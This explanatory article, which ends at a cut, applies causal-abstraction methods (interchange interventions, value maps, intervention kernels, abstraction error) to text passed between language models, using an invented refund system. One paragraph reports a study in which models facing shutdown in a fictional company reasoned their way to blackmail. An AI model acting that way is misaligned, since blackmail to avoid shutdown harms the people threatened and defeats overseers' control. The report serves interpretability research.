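# Treating natural-language messages between models as causal variables

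## Interchange interventions and systems that pass text

Many systems built on large language models use several models that work in turn and pass text to one another. For example, one model might read a document and write a summary, and a second model might read the summary and decide what to do. A *message* is any text that one component passes to another, such as a report, a plan, the output of a software tool or a retrieved passage. The *sender* is the component that produces the message, and the *receiver* is the model that reads it.

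To find out what the receiver's decision depends on, an auditor can replace the message with a different one, re-run everything that comes after it, and compare the outcome with the prediction of a simple causal model of the system. The method comes from research on neural networks, where researchers swap internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) instead of text. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied the full procedure to free-text messages between language models. The evidence comes from related experiments, mostly on edited reasoning traces, replayed agent runs and messages that are not text.

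### Structural causal models and the do-operation

A structural causal model describes a system with a set of variables and equations, where each equation gives one variable's value as a function of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and 0 otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and if the meat is on the grill, the flame determines how well it cooks. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the equations give a flame of 3 and well-done meat. In the model's graph, an arrow runs from one variable to another when the first appears in the equation for the second.

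Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation and leaving the others alone. To set the flame to 1, we replace the equation for the flame with "Flame = 1". The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because a change travels only forward along the arrows. Judea Pearl, who developed the framework, writes this operation as do(Flame = 1).

The notation distinguishes intervening from observing. Seeing a low flame suggests that the knob is low, but forcing the flame down reveals nothing about the knob. *Causality, mediation and time* illustrates the difference with a confounder, a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Intervening on the supposed cause removes the arrow from the confounder to that cause and changes nothing else, so any remaining association between cause and effect comes from the cause.

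The grill is deterministic, but the framework allows randomness. In Pearl's definition, which *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* reproduces, each equation also takes a random disturbance as an input, and the model includes a probability distribution over these disturbances. A language model that samples its words fits this form because its text is a function of its prompt and a random draw.

### Causal abstraction

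A neural network's weights and activations give a complete causal description of it, but that description is far too detailed for answering the questions people have, such as whether the network applies a rule it was supposed to apply. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a small, readable model (the *high-level* model) can stand in for the detailed one (the *low-level* model).

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the relation through an alignment. The alignment assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, and it supplies a map from the states of that group to the values of the high-level variable. Low-level variables outside every group drop out of the description. Together the maps yield a function τ, which translates complete low-level states into high-level states, and a function ω, which translates low-level interventions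 into high-level ones. The high-level model H is an abstraction of the low-level model L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Solve(L under i)) = Solve(H under ω(i)),

where "Solve" stands for the values that satisfy all the equations. On the left, someone intervenes on the detailed system, lets it run and then summarises the result. On the right, the same person translates the intervention first and works out the result in the small model. The two routes must arrive at the same place. An abstraction is therefore a claim about what interventions will do, and a match between ordinary inputs and outputs is not enough to establish it.

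Usually, an expert proposes a high-level model and then evaluates whether the low-level system implements it, as Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) describe in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*. When the system is a computer program, the low-level model is unusually reliable. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that a neural network is perfectly known, whereas a low-level model in the sciences only approximates something we can't access directly. A company that rents out a language model may keep its weights secret, but a customer can still run it on any text.

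### One swap by hand

The standard test of an abstraction is the *interchange intervention*. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general method for it. The experimenter takes the value a variable had in one run, the *source run*, sets the same variable to that value in another, the *base run*, and recomputes everything downstream.

A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes a hypothetical network with three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3, that takes in three numbers and always returns their correct sum. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum S1, keeps the third number in a separate state w, and then adds S1 and w. Correct sums alone cannot confirm this, since a network could reach the same totals in other ways.

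| Run of the high-level model | Inputs | S1 | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 3, 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Source | 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Base, with S1 from the source | 1, 3, 5 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The third row gives the prediction. The hypothesis is that L3 plays the part of S1 in the network. The experimenter runs the network on both inputs, replaces L3's activation in the base run with its activation from the source run, and lets the output neuron compute its result. The network is imaginary, so there is no measurement to report, but an output of 14 would support the hypothesis. Neither run produces 14 on its own. If L3 had no influence, the output would stay at 9, and if L3 alone carried the whole sum, the output would be 15.

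The hypothesis covers every pair of inputs, so agreement on one swap is only one piece of evidence for it. If each input is three digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. For larger systems, researchers report the share of swaps on which the two models agree. That share can be low even when ordinary accuracy is perfect, according to the Stanford AI Lab post.

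A swap also tests whether information affects the output, while a *probe*, a small model trained to read some piece of information off the activations, tests only whether the information is present. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which a probe finds information that, by design, plays no part in the output. Likewise, a message between models may contain a date that has no effect on what the receiver does.

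### Two models as a causal graph

A system with one sender and one receiver has a simple graph:

```
input (C) ---> [sender] ---> message (M) ---> [receiver] ---> outcome (Y)
    |                                              ^
    +------------- any other path -----------------+
```

The models in square brackets are mechanisms, and the texts and decisions are variables. The equations are M = f(C, U) and Y = g(M, C, W), where f is the sender, g is the receiver, and U and W are the random draws used in their sampling. C appears in the second equation only if the input can reach the receiver without passing through the message, for example when both models get the customer's original e-mail or share a memory.

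Several recent papers draw graphs of this type for language models. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), the variables are a user's prompt, the agent's action, the feedback from its environment and the agent's final report. *Project Ariadne* (2026) treats a model's answer as a function of the question and the reasoning the model wrote beforehand, so the question influences the answer both directly and through the reasoning. The model writes this reasoning for its own use rather than as a message to another model, but the graph has the same shape.

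The second path matters because effects along two paths can cancel out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a case in which Suzy throws a rock at a window, and Billy would have thrown his if she had not. The window breaks either way, so changing Suzy's action makes no net difference. Her influence shows up only if Billy's action is held fixed at what he actually did, which was not to throw. Swapping a message similarly holds the input at its base value and cuts the arrow from the sender, leaving only the influence that runs through the text. A log in which late dates in messages go together with refusals could not isolate that influence, because the receiver might have taken the date from the receipt.

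If the second path is open, the new message may also contradict other information the receiver has. For example, if the message gives one purchase date and the receipt gives another, the receiver may respond to the contradiction rather than to the new date.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the do-operation to whole agent runs. The tool treats a run as a sequence of states, actions and tool results that ends in an outcome score between 0 and 1. A developer can force an action, replace a tool result, edit the history, resample a decision or switch to another model, and the agent then makes all later decisions again. These operations act on particular texts and actions, with no high-level variable above them. A result can therefore show that replacing a tool output changed the outcome, but not which part of the output's content was responsible. Causal abstraction would add a claim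 about the responsible content, which would need separate justification.

### What is easier with text, and what is harder

Finding the right place to intervene inside a network is much of the work. Nothing marks L3 as the location of S1, and a variable may be spread over many neurons. The Stanford AI Lab post calls the set of possible alignments in current models astronomically large. A message, by contrast, is at a known place in the log, where anyone can read it. The experimenter can replace it character for character, and another laboratory can repeat the replacement exactly.

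Assigning the values is harder. In the addition example, arithmetic supplies them. For a trained network, Geiger and colleagues give an activation the value that the high-level model computes on the same input. This method would label a message about a 12-day-old purchase as "inside the window". But a sender can misread a receipt or leave the date out, and then the label fits the claim but not the text of the message. Geiger and colleagues also warn that the abstraction fails if two inputs produce the same internal state while the high-level model gives them different values. Two different claims can easily lead a sender to write "the receipt is in order", so an experimenter needs to establish whether a message has a single value before swapping it.

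There are also too many possible texts to check one by one. One worked example in *Causal Abstraction* has 81 possible inputs and 6,561 swaps with a single source, and the paper's accompanying code verifies that the two models agree on all the interventions the alignment covers. No complete list exists for English sentences. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) explains that one high-level intervention can correspond to several low-level ones, because many detailed states share a high-level value. "Outside the window", for example, corresponds to every wording that puts the purchase too far back. An exact abstraction would need all these wordings to have the same effect, but an experimenter can try only a few.

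Then there is chance. Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their theory because they have deterministic networks in mind, although they credit earlier authors with probabilistic versions. A sender that samples its words writes different messages about the same claim, and a receiver can give different answers to the same message. Shah points out that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way providers process requests in batches. A single model on a local machine with a fixed random seed did replay exactly. For the rest, the comparison has to be between distributions of outcomes. If V is the high-level variable for the message, and V alone fixes the high-level decision, the requirement becomes

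P(Y | C = c, do(M = m)) = P(decision | do(V = v))

for every input c and every text m that has the value v.

In longer exchanges, the receiver's changed answer becomes part of what other models read next. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents that play repeated games. An experimenter who changes one action without regenerating the later play may miss the effect on the whole system.

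### An invented refund system

In an invented example with most of these features, a shop handles refunds with two language models. The sender reads a customer's claim and a receipt and writes one message. The receiver reads the message and its own instructions, which allow refunds up to 30 days after purchase, and answers "refund" or "refuse". In the basic version, the receiver has no access to the claim or the receipt, so the graph's only path from them to the answer runs through the message.

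The high-level model has three variables in a chain. The first is the number of days since purchase. The second, V, is "yes" if that number is at most 30 and "no" otherwise. The third is the decision, which is "refund" if V is "yes" and "refuse" if V is "no". In the base run, a customer bought a kettle 12 days ago, so V is "yes" and the model predicts a refund. In the source run, a customer bought a lamp 45 days ago, so V is "no" and the model predicts a refusal. The interchange intervention sets V to "no" in the base run, and the predicted decision changes to "refuse".

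The obvious way to do the same to the real system is to replace the message about the kettle with the message about the lamp. This operation is well defined. If the receiver then refuses more often, the experimenter can report that changing the text raised the refusal rate, without relying on a theory of meaning.

The conclusion that V caused the refusals is stronger. The two messages differ in product as well as date, and perhaps in length, tone, or whether the sender mentioned a scratch. A receiver that refused every claim about a lamp would produce the same result.

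The swap is also a weaker test here than in the addition example. There, the base run still contributed its third number, so the predicted output of 14 differed from the output of both runs. In the refund chain, the predicted output is the decision from the source run. The receiver's only input is the message and its fixed instructions, so swapping in the complete lamp message repeats the source run, and any receiver that refused the lamp claim, for whatever reason, will probably pass. A more informative replacement would still be about the kettle, in nearly the same words, and would move only the purchase date outside the window. Neither run contains such a message, so the experimenter has to write it, and has to decide beforehand which features of a message belong to V and which are only wording.

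## When a message can be given a single value

To swap the value of a message, an experimenter needs a rule that assigns a value to each text. This rule is the *value map*, written v. In the refund example, v applies the 30-day limit to the purchase date in the message and returns "yes" or "no". Everything the map does not use, such as length, sentence order and tone, belongs to the *surface form*.

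Anyone can write down such a rule. For "set V to yes" to describe a single experiment, however, the features that the rule ignores must also make no difference to the receiver. Let m and m' be two texts, let Y be the outcome, and let c be the receiver's context, which is everything it works from apart from the message, such as its instructions and any other documents. The condition is

if v(m) = v(m'), then P(Y | do(M = m), c) = P(Y | do(M = m'), c)

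for every context c in a set that the experimenter declares beforehand.

The condition compares texts only with each other. A receiver that refused refunds for all recent purchases and granted them for all old ones would satisfy it, although the high-level model would be wrong about every decision. The condition therefore doesn't establish that "yes" leads to a refund, but that question has a definite answer only if all the texts that count as "yes" have the same effect.

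In the invented refund system, suppose the receiver grants a refund 96% of the time when the message says plainly that the customer bought the kettle 12 days ago. When the sender hedges ("the purchase appears to date from about 12 days ago"), the rate is 78%. Both messages have the value "yes", so the condition fails, and the refund rate when V is "yes" depends on how the sender worded the message.

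### Total cholesterol

Medical research had the same problem with total cholesterol. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) retells the case, which Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used in 2004 to illustrate ambiguous interventions. Researchers once thought that total blood cholesterol was important for heart disease risk, and they assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that a higher total increased heart disease, and others found that a higher total reduced it.

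Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). On the current view, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so "raise total cholesterol" doesn't name a single intervention.

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, give a simplified numerical example of this. In their model, LDL and HDL vary independently around zero by equal amounts, and the average disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL. If nobody intervenes, people whose total is one point higher have a score half a point higher on average. A researcher who recorded only totals would therefore expect any diet that raises the total by one point to raise the score by half a point. But a diet that adds the point through LDL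 raises the score by two points, one that adds it through HDL lowers the score by one point, and one that splits it evenly raises the score by the expected half point. The researcher's model could pass a test with the third diet and fail with the other two.

Components can sometimes be added together without causing this problem. In *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, Weichwald and Peters (2020) consider a variant in which LDL and HDL have equal effects on the disease. Their total then predicts the result of every diet, regardless of how much of each it contains. A coarse variable is acceptable if the details it leaves out have no separate influence on the outcome. In the refund system, hedging does have a separate influence, and the plain and hedged wordings correspond to diets with the same total but different amounts of LDL and HDL.

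### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues respond to the cholesterol problem with a strict definition. The modeller lists the low-level interventions that are allowed. The high-level model is an *exact transformation* of the low-level one if, for every intervention i on the list,

distribution of τ(X) under do(i) = distribution of Y under do(ω(i)),

where X stands for all the low-level variables and Y here stands for all the high-level ones. This is the requirement of causal abstraction, with the same translations τ and ω, stated for distributions and for a limited list of interventions. The function ω must also reach every high-level intervention, so that each has at least one counterpart in the real system.

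If do(M = m) and do(M = m') both translate into do(V = yes), exactness requires the outcome distribution under each to equal the high-level distribution under do(V = yes), so the two must equal each other. In the refund example, the two wordings give different probabilities, 96% and 78%, so a model with only "yes" and "no" can't be exact while both wordings are on the list.

An experimenter could make it exact by taking the hedged wording off the list. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their examples depend on such limits and would fail with larger sets of interventions. But a result for plain messages may not hold for hedged ones, and if the real sender hedges often, the experiment has left out part of the system's ordinary behaviour.

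The definition also requires ω to preserve order, which matters when one variable covers several texts. In one of the paper's examples, a high-level variable is the sum of X1 and X2, and X1 is 1 by default. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting X1 to 0 as well makes it 0. The second step leaves the first in place in the low-level model but contradicts it in the high-level model, because the sum can't be set to both 1 and 0 at once. The same conflict could arise if V summarised two messages and the experimenter replaced them one after the other.

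### Causal classes

Another approach is to work out the values from the effects. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) puts two detailed states of a system in the same *causal class* if setting the system to either one produces the same distribution of outcomes. The paper distinguishes a manipulation, which fixes every low-level detail, from a macro-level do-operation, which sets the class to some value by manipulating the system into any one state in that class. Any state in the class will do, because they all have the same effect.

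A simulated neuroscience experiment demonstrates the method. A set of 10,000 images contains equal numbers with a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. A horizontal bar makes a group of simulated neurons fire in a single pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes the same group fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. Bar position and pixel noise have no effect. The algorithm estimates the distribution of responses to each image and groups images with similar distributions. It recovers the four classes without labels for the bars.

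In a given context, a value map satisfies the condition exactly when all texts that share a value belong to the same causal class. The map can be no coarser than the classes, because merging two of them loses information about effects. Splitting a class is allowed but adds no such information. The plain and hedged messages about the kettle belong to different classes, so a valid map must give them different values, such as "yes, stated plainly" and "yes, hedged". This keeps all the messages in the experiment, but the high-level model is no longer about the purchase date alone.

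Causal classes also need not match any category a reader would recognise. If a sympathetic message about a 45-day-old purchase led to a refund 78% of the time, it would be in the same class as the hedged message about a 12-day-old one. An experimenter could not tell a new message's class from its text and would have to run the receiver. An auditor who wants to know whether the receiver follows the 30-day rule needs values based on the content of messages.

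Chalupka and colleagues note that the algorithm works perfectly only if the outcome probabilities change smoothly from one input to the next, which is a further limitation for text. Changing a few pixels rarely matters in their images, but inserting "not" can reverse a message's meaning, so the effects of a sentence may be a poor guide to the effects of similarly worded ones.

### The intervention kernel

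An experimenter can also keep the coarse variable and state exactly how it will be set. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, give each high-level variable two maps. A measurement function computes the variable's value from the low-level state, and for messages this is the value map. An *intervention kernel* assigns each high-level value a probability distribution over low-level settings. For messages, K(m | v) is the probability that the experimenter inserts text m when setting V to v. A sensible kernel gives positive probability only to texts whose value is v.

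Rischel and Weichwald prefer a kernel to a list of allowed interventions because a kernel can record that some settings are more likely than others, while a list can only include or exclude a setting. They apply the kernel to cholesterol too. A model that uses total cholesterol will be fairly accurate if doctors raise the total only through a few diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, and less accurate if any diet is possible.

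The kernel makes "set V to v" a definite procedure with two steps. The experimenter draws a text m from K(· | v) and puts it in place of the message, and then the receiver produces the outcome. If the draw doesn't depend on anything else that affects the outcome, the probability of drawing m and then getting outcome Y is K(m | v) × P(Y | do(M = m), c). Adding this up over all texts gives

P(Y | do(V = v), c) = Σ_m K(m | v) · P(Y | do(M = m), c).

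If the condition holds, the second factor equals p for every text in the sum. Because the probabilities K(m | v) add up to 1, the total is p for any kernel. An experimenter with a valid value map can therefore choose any convenient wording. If the condition fails, the total is an average that depends on the weights K(m | v).

In the refund example, let h be the share of hedged messages that the kernel produces for "yes". The refund rate is 96(1 − h) + 78h = 96 − 18h per cent. A kernel that hedges half the time gives 0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 78 = 87%, and one that hedges one time in five gives 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 78 = 92.4%. Two laboratories could study the same receiver with the same value map, report these two numbers, and both be right. The difference of 5.4 points comes entirely from how often their kernels hedge.

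In a comparison between "yes" and "no", the measured effect of V includes an effect of hedging if the texts for "yes" are mostly plain and the texts for "no" are mostly hedged. Using the same mix of plain and hedged wording for both values removes this source of error, although the receiver might still react differently to a hedged "yes" than to a hedged "no".

The right kernel depends on the question. To learn what changing V would do in the system as it normally runs, an experimenter should use the wordings that the real sender produces, with the same frequencies. A fixed template is easier for others to reproduce, but it shows the effect of changing V only for messages that use that template.

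### Abstraction error

Given a kernel, an experimenter can measure how far a high-level model is from the real system. Rischel and Weichwald's measure is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether an outcome is drawn from the high-level model's prediction or from the real system after an intervention drawn from the kernel. The divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the flip. Its square root is a distance that runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same outcome. The *abstraction error* is the largest such distance over all high-level interventions, including no intervention.

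The high-level model of the refund system predicts a refund whenever V is "yes". We can calculate its distance from the real decisions for different kernels.

| Share of hedged texts for "yes" | Refund rate | Distance from "always refund" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 0.14 |
| One in five | 92.4% | 0.20 |
| Half | 87% | 0.26 |
| All | 78% | 0.35 |

These distances cover only the decision when V is set to "yes", so the whole model's error is at least this large.

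Rischel and Weichwald expect a large error when the low-level interventions behind one high-level value have very different effects, but averaging can hide such differences. Suppose the real sender hedges one message in five for reasons unrelated to the claim, and the kernel hedges at the same rate. A high-level model that predicts a refund with probability 0.924 for "yes" will then match both the ordinary runs and the runs in which someone sets V. Its distance for "yes" is zero, even though hedging lowers a customer's chance of a refund by 18 percentage points. With the half-and-half kernel, no single probability fits both kinds of run, because the refund rate is 92.4% in ordinary runs and 87% when someone sets V. Anyone who reports an average should therefore also report the rate for each wording.

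The choice of distance matters if the experimenter simplifies messages in stages, for example by first turning each message into a short record of dates and products and then turning the record into "yes" or "no". With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the overall error is never more than the sum of the errors of the two stages. Other measures don't guarantee this. Rischel and Weichwald give an example with two air conditioners in a room, where a modeller first deletes one air conditioner's influence on the temperature and then the other's. By the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two distributions, the stages have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the overall error is 1.52. By their own measure, the stages have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the overall error is 0.37.

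### Which edits count as setting the value

A kernel specifies which texts the experimenter will use, but it does not establish why only those texts count as ways to set V. Rischel and Weichwald mention three ways to set the reading of a room thermometer: light a lighter next to it, tape the needle in place, or replace it with a digital one that shows no decimals. All three might count as "setting the temperature" in a model whose variable is the thermometer's reading, but they affect the room very differently.

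Jørgensen and colleagues use a dialogue between two invented researchers to show where this can lead. Sofia believes that A causes B. She tells Omar that if he sets B to 5, the distribution of A will stay the same. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too. When he tries something else and gets the result she predicted, she accepts this attempt as the correct intervention. She could have defended a false model in the same way. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as an intervention only when its results match the model's prediction for that intervention, every model that fits the undisturbed data is valid, and no experiment can refute it.

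An experimenter who works with messages could easily fall into the same circular reasoning. They might see a refund rate of 78% for a hedged message, decide that the message isn't a proper "yes", and leave it out. Removing every text that behaves differently would produce a collection that satisfies the condition, whatever the value map. The condition is a real test only if the experimenter fixes the value map and the rule for selecting texts before looking at the receiver's answers. Similarly, values that come from causal classes have to be tested on new texts, because the texts used to form the classes will agree with them more or less automatically.

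The circle is hard to avoid by general principles. Jørgensen and colleagues list four rules that all sound reasonable:

- If the results of an action match those of an intervention in the model, the action counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller has included.
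- An action that creates dependencies which the model's graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

Any interpretation that obeys all four rules is provably the circular one, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. A modeller who wants testable predictions therefore has to give up one of the rules.

One solution is to count only the simplest action that achieves the desired value, but people can disagree about which action is simplest. In an example by Jørgensen and colleagues, a figure can walk to one of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left positions give a reward of +1 and the third gives −1. A model based on random walks predicts that going left earns +1 two times out of three. This is correct if "go left" means picking one of the three left positions at random, which is simple in the sense that it specifies very little.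 If the simplest action is instead the shortest walk, the figure always goes to the nearest left position, which gives −1, and the prediction is wrong. Similarly, using one short template for every "yes" message is convenient, but the template may be untypical of the messages the model is supposed to describe.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, ask what qualifies an action as an intervention on one variable *only*. They imagine a closed box with a row of knobs and a row of meters. To find out whether the third knob acts only on the third meter, someone can open the box and follow the wires, or turn the knob and watch the meters. The second method is circular, because the third meter may itself influence the others, and an observer would have to know this already to tell the knob's direct effects on them from its indirect effects through the third meter. Janzing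 and Garrido Mejia propose declaring a set of *elementary actions* first, then defining the causal structure so that each of these actions changes only one mechanism. For messages, the declared action might be "replace the purchase date and leave every other character alone". The drawback is that a researcher who declared a different set of edits could arrive at a different causal structure.

Some variables can't change alone under any declaration. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give the example of the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. These always add up to 24, so nobody can work an extra hour without cutting something else, and the effect of more work on health can't be separated from the effect of less sleep or exercise. Similarly, a sender with a strict word limit would have to drop something else to add a warning about the receipt.

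Messages have an advantage over diets and thermometers because it is clear what it means to replace one string with another. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, theories of causal abstraction usually translate a high-level intervention into a low-level one without settling which real actions count as the low-level one. They see neural networks as an exception, because it is clear what it means to set an activation. Messages are an exception for the same reason, so the whole difficulty is in the step from the string to V.

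### Maps that are too fine or too coarse

A value map can satisfy the condition without being useful. A map that gives every text its own value always satisfies it, because the kernel can then produce only one text for each value. But such a map predicts nothing about untried texts, and the high-level model becomes a table with one row for every possible message.

At the other extreme, a map can give all texts the same value. The condition then requires every possible message to produce the same distribution of outcomes, so it holds only if the receiver ignores the message in all the declared contexts. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss a constant representation that is always valid, but theirs reduces the whole system to a single constant, which leaves no outcomes to predict incorrectly. A model that makes only the messages constant must still account for the receiver's decisions, so it fails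 if those decisions depend on the date in the message.

A useful map lies between these extremes, balancing how many texts share a value against how similar their effects are. The refund map could exclude hedged texts and keep only "yes" and "no", or it could add a value for hedged texts. An experimenter can also change which outcome is measured. A message about a kettle and a message about a lamp will almost never have the same effect if Y is the receiver's complete reply, since the reply will mention the product, but they may well if Y is only "refund" or "refuse".

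### Other receivers and contexts

A value map that works for one receiver can fail for another, because the condition depends on what the receiver does with the text. In the invented example, suppose a second shop uses the same sender and map, but its receiver allows refunds only up to 14 days after purchase. Messages about purchases 12 and 20 days ago both have the value "yes", but this receiver will treat them differently. Replacing the receiver's model while keeping its instructions can have a similar effect, because one model may overlook a hedge such as "appears to" while another may treat it as a reason to refuse.

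The context matters in the same way. If the first shop tells its receiver to accept returns up to 60 days after purchase during the holidays, messages about purchases 45 and 90 days ago no longer have the same effect, although the map gives both the value "no". The receiver's other information can also make a map invalid. "12 days ago" and "20 days ago" may have the same effect on a receiver that has only the message, but not on one that can check the receipt.

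Two texts are in the same causal class across a set of contexts only if they have the same effect in every one of them. Adding a context can therefore split classes but never merge them. Requiring the same effect in every conceivable context would be too strict, because a context could include instructions for the receiver to grant a refund only when the message has an even number of words. "The customer bought the kettle 12 days ago" has eight words, so adding "electric" before "kettle" would turn a refund into a refusal. With enough instructions of this kind, no two different texts would have the same effect, and the only valid map would give every text its own value. An experimenter therefore has to declare the set of contexts along with the map, and test the wordings in several of them with enough repeated runs to compare the outcome distributions.

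## Choosing the values of messages, plans and tool outputs

The value map in the refund example returns only "yes" or "no", but an experimenter could describe the same message in many other ways. Suppose the sender writes:

> The receipt appears to show that the customer bought the kettle 12 days ago. She says the base arrived scratched. I recommend a refund.

The table compares six ways of giving this invented message a value. A *speech act* is what someone does by saying something, such as reporting, requesting or recommending. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts on similar subjects usually get similar lists.

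| Scheme | Value of the message | What it discards | Who or what extracts it | How to measure errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | The complete string | Nothing | Nobody | No errors to measure |
| Typed fields | days: 12; product: kettle; damage: scratch; advice: refund | Anything without a field, here the hedge | A parser or a language model | Compare each field with human labels |
| Asserted propositions | Purchase 12 days ago (receipt, uncertain); scratch (customer's word); refund advisable | Order, emphasis, tone | A language model or a person | Count missed and invented propositions |
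| Speech act | Recommendation | Date, product, damage | A classifier or a person | Compare with human labels, category by category |
| Embedding cluster | A group of similar messages | Differences that the embedding hardly registers | An embedding model and a clustering algorithm | Repeat the clustering and have people read samples |
| Response class | Texts with similar refund rates | Everything that has no effect on the receiver | The receiver, over many runs | Compare predicted and actual rates on new texts |

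According to Geiger and colleagues, building a high-level model from a detailed one consists of three operations: leaving out variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. The refund model leaves out the scratch, merges the purchase date and the claim date into the number of days between them, and merges all the numbers up to 30 into "yes". An experimenter can question each step separately. If the receiver treats scratched goods differently, leaving out the scratch was a mistake, even if the dates work as predicted.

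In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied two of the schemes to the reasoning traces that models write before they answer. In one experiment, models played an assistant at a fictional company that was about to shut it down. A language model sorted sentences from the traces that ended in blackmail by function, using categories such as "plan generation" and "self-preservation". Removing the content of self-preservation sentences hardly changed the decisions, while plan-generation sentences had a larger effect. These results are category averages, so they don't show what any particular plan would do.

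In another experiment, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job applicant, and varied only the applicant's name. They replaced names and pronouns in the model's reasoning with neutral words, and an algorithm grouped the sentences about each CV into 32 clusters by their embeddings. Sentences that called the applicant overqualified tended to push the model towards "no". On average, the presence or absence of sentences from the clusters accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between names typical of Black women and names typical of White men. The researchers estimated this percentage with a regression, not by swapping sentences, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs.

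These clusters suit questions about topics. They could easily fail in the refund system, because "12 days ago" and "45 days ago" differ by only two digits and might end up in the same cluster.

### Extraction error

To measure how often an extractor is wrong, the experimenter has a person label a random sample of messages without seeing the extractor's output, then counts the disagreements. If the extractor returns a list of propositions, the experimenter counts both the propositions it missed and the ones it got wrong. For example, if a message asserts three things and the extractor returns four, of which two are correct, it has missed a third of the content and half of its output is wrong. A second person should label some of the same messages to show how often people disagree with each other, for example about whether "I recommend a refund" is a recommendation or a polite request.

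The experimenter should report the extractor's errors separately for each value, because overall accuracy can be misleading. If 90% of claims are inside the refund window, an extractor that always answers "yes" is right 90% of the time but useless for the experiment. If a person checks only 200 messages and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Messages that the experimenter has edited need a separate check, because the extractor may be less accurate on them than on the sender's ordinary messages.

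Random extraction errors make a good high-level model look worse than it is. Suppose the receiver always follows the 30-day rule, but the extractor gives the wrong value for 5% of messages. The receiver will seem to break the rule in 5% of runs.

Errors that the extractor shares with the receiver are harder to notice. In the invented system, suppose a customer makes a claim on 10 April and the message gives the purchase date as "3/4". If the shop writes the month first, the purchase was on 4 March, 37 days before the claim. But an extractor that puts the day first will read 3 April, 7 days before the claim, and return "yes". If the receiver runs on the same language model, it may make the same mistake and grant the refund. The high-level model then appears to predict the decision correctly, although the extractor gave the message the wrong value. Using a different model as the extractor makes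 shared errors less likely, but detecting them requires comparing the extractor's values with labels from people who know the shop's date format.

### Tool outputs

A tool output often comes with a schema, which lists the fields and their types. A short program can then extract the values, and the experimenter can test the program on records with known contents. However, the experimenter still has to make several decisions that the schema doesn't settle.

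Messages can state the same quantity in different units, such as 288 hours and 12 days, or leave the unit unclear, such as a price of 3900 that may be in cents. The program can convert everything to one unit, but the receiver reads the original text. For example, it may take the number 12 in a field called "age" to mean 12 months. The experimenter therefore has to test whether the receiver treats "288 hours" and "12 days" alike, even if the schema makes them equal.

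Missing data need more care. An empty purchase date could mean that the shop has no record of the order, that the record has no date, or that the database didn't respond. A sensible receiver might refuse in the first case, ask the customer for a receipt in the second and try again in the third. Mapping all three to "no" would give one value to texts with different effects. A better set of values would be "inside the window", "outside the window", "no such order", "date missing" and "tool failed".

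Default values can hide the problem. If the tool returns 0 whenever it has no date, the program will treat the kettle as bought today and return "inside the window". Each step follows the schema, so people will find the mistake only if they compare the output with the shop's records.

The error messages "Timeout after 30 s" and "connection lost" could share the value "tool failed" if the receiver retries after both. "Access denied" probably needs a separate value, because retrying would be pointless.

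### Plans

A numbered plan puts its steps in an order, but often only part of the order matters. In these two invented plans, the receiver has to carry out the steps:

```
Plan A                       Plan B
1. Look up the order         1. Check the photo
2. Check the photo           2. Look up the order
3. Issue the refund          3. Issue the refund
4. E-mail the customer       4. E-mail the customer

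Dependencies in both plans:

look up the order ---+
                     +---> issue the refund ---> e-mail the customer
check the photo -----+
```

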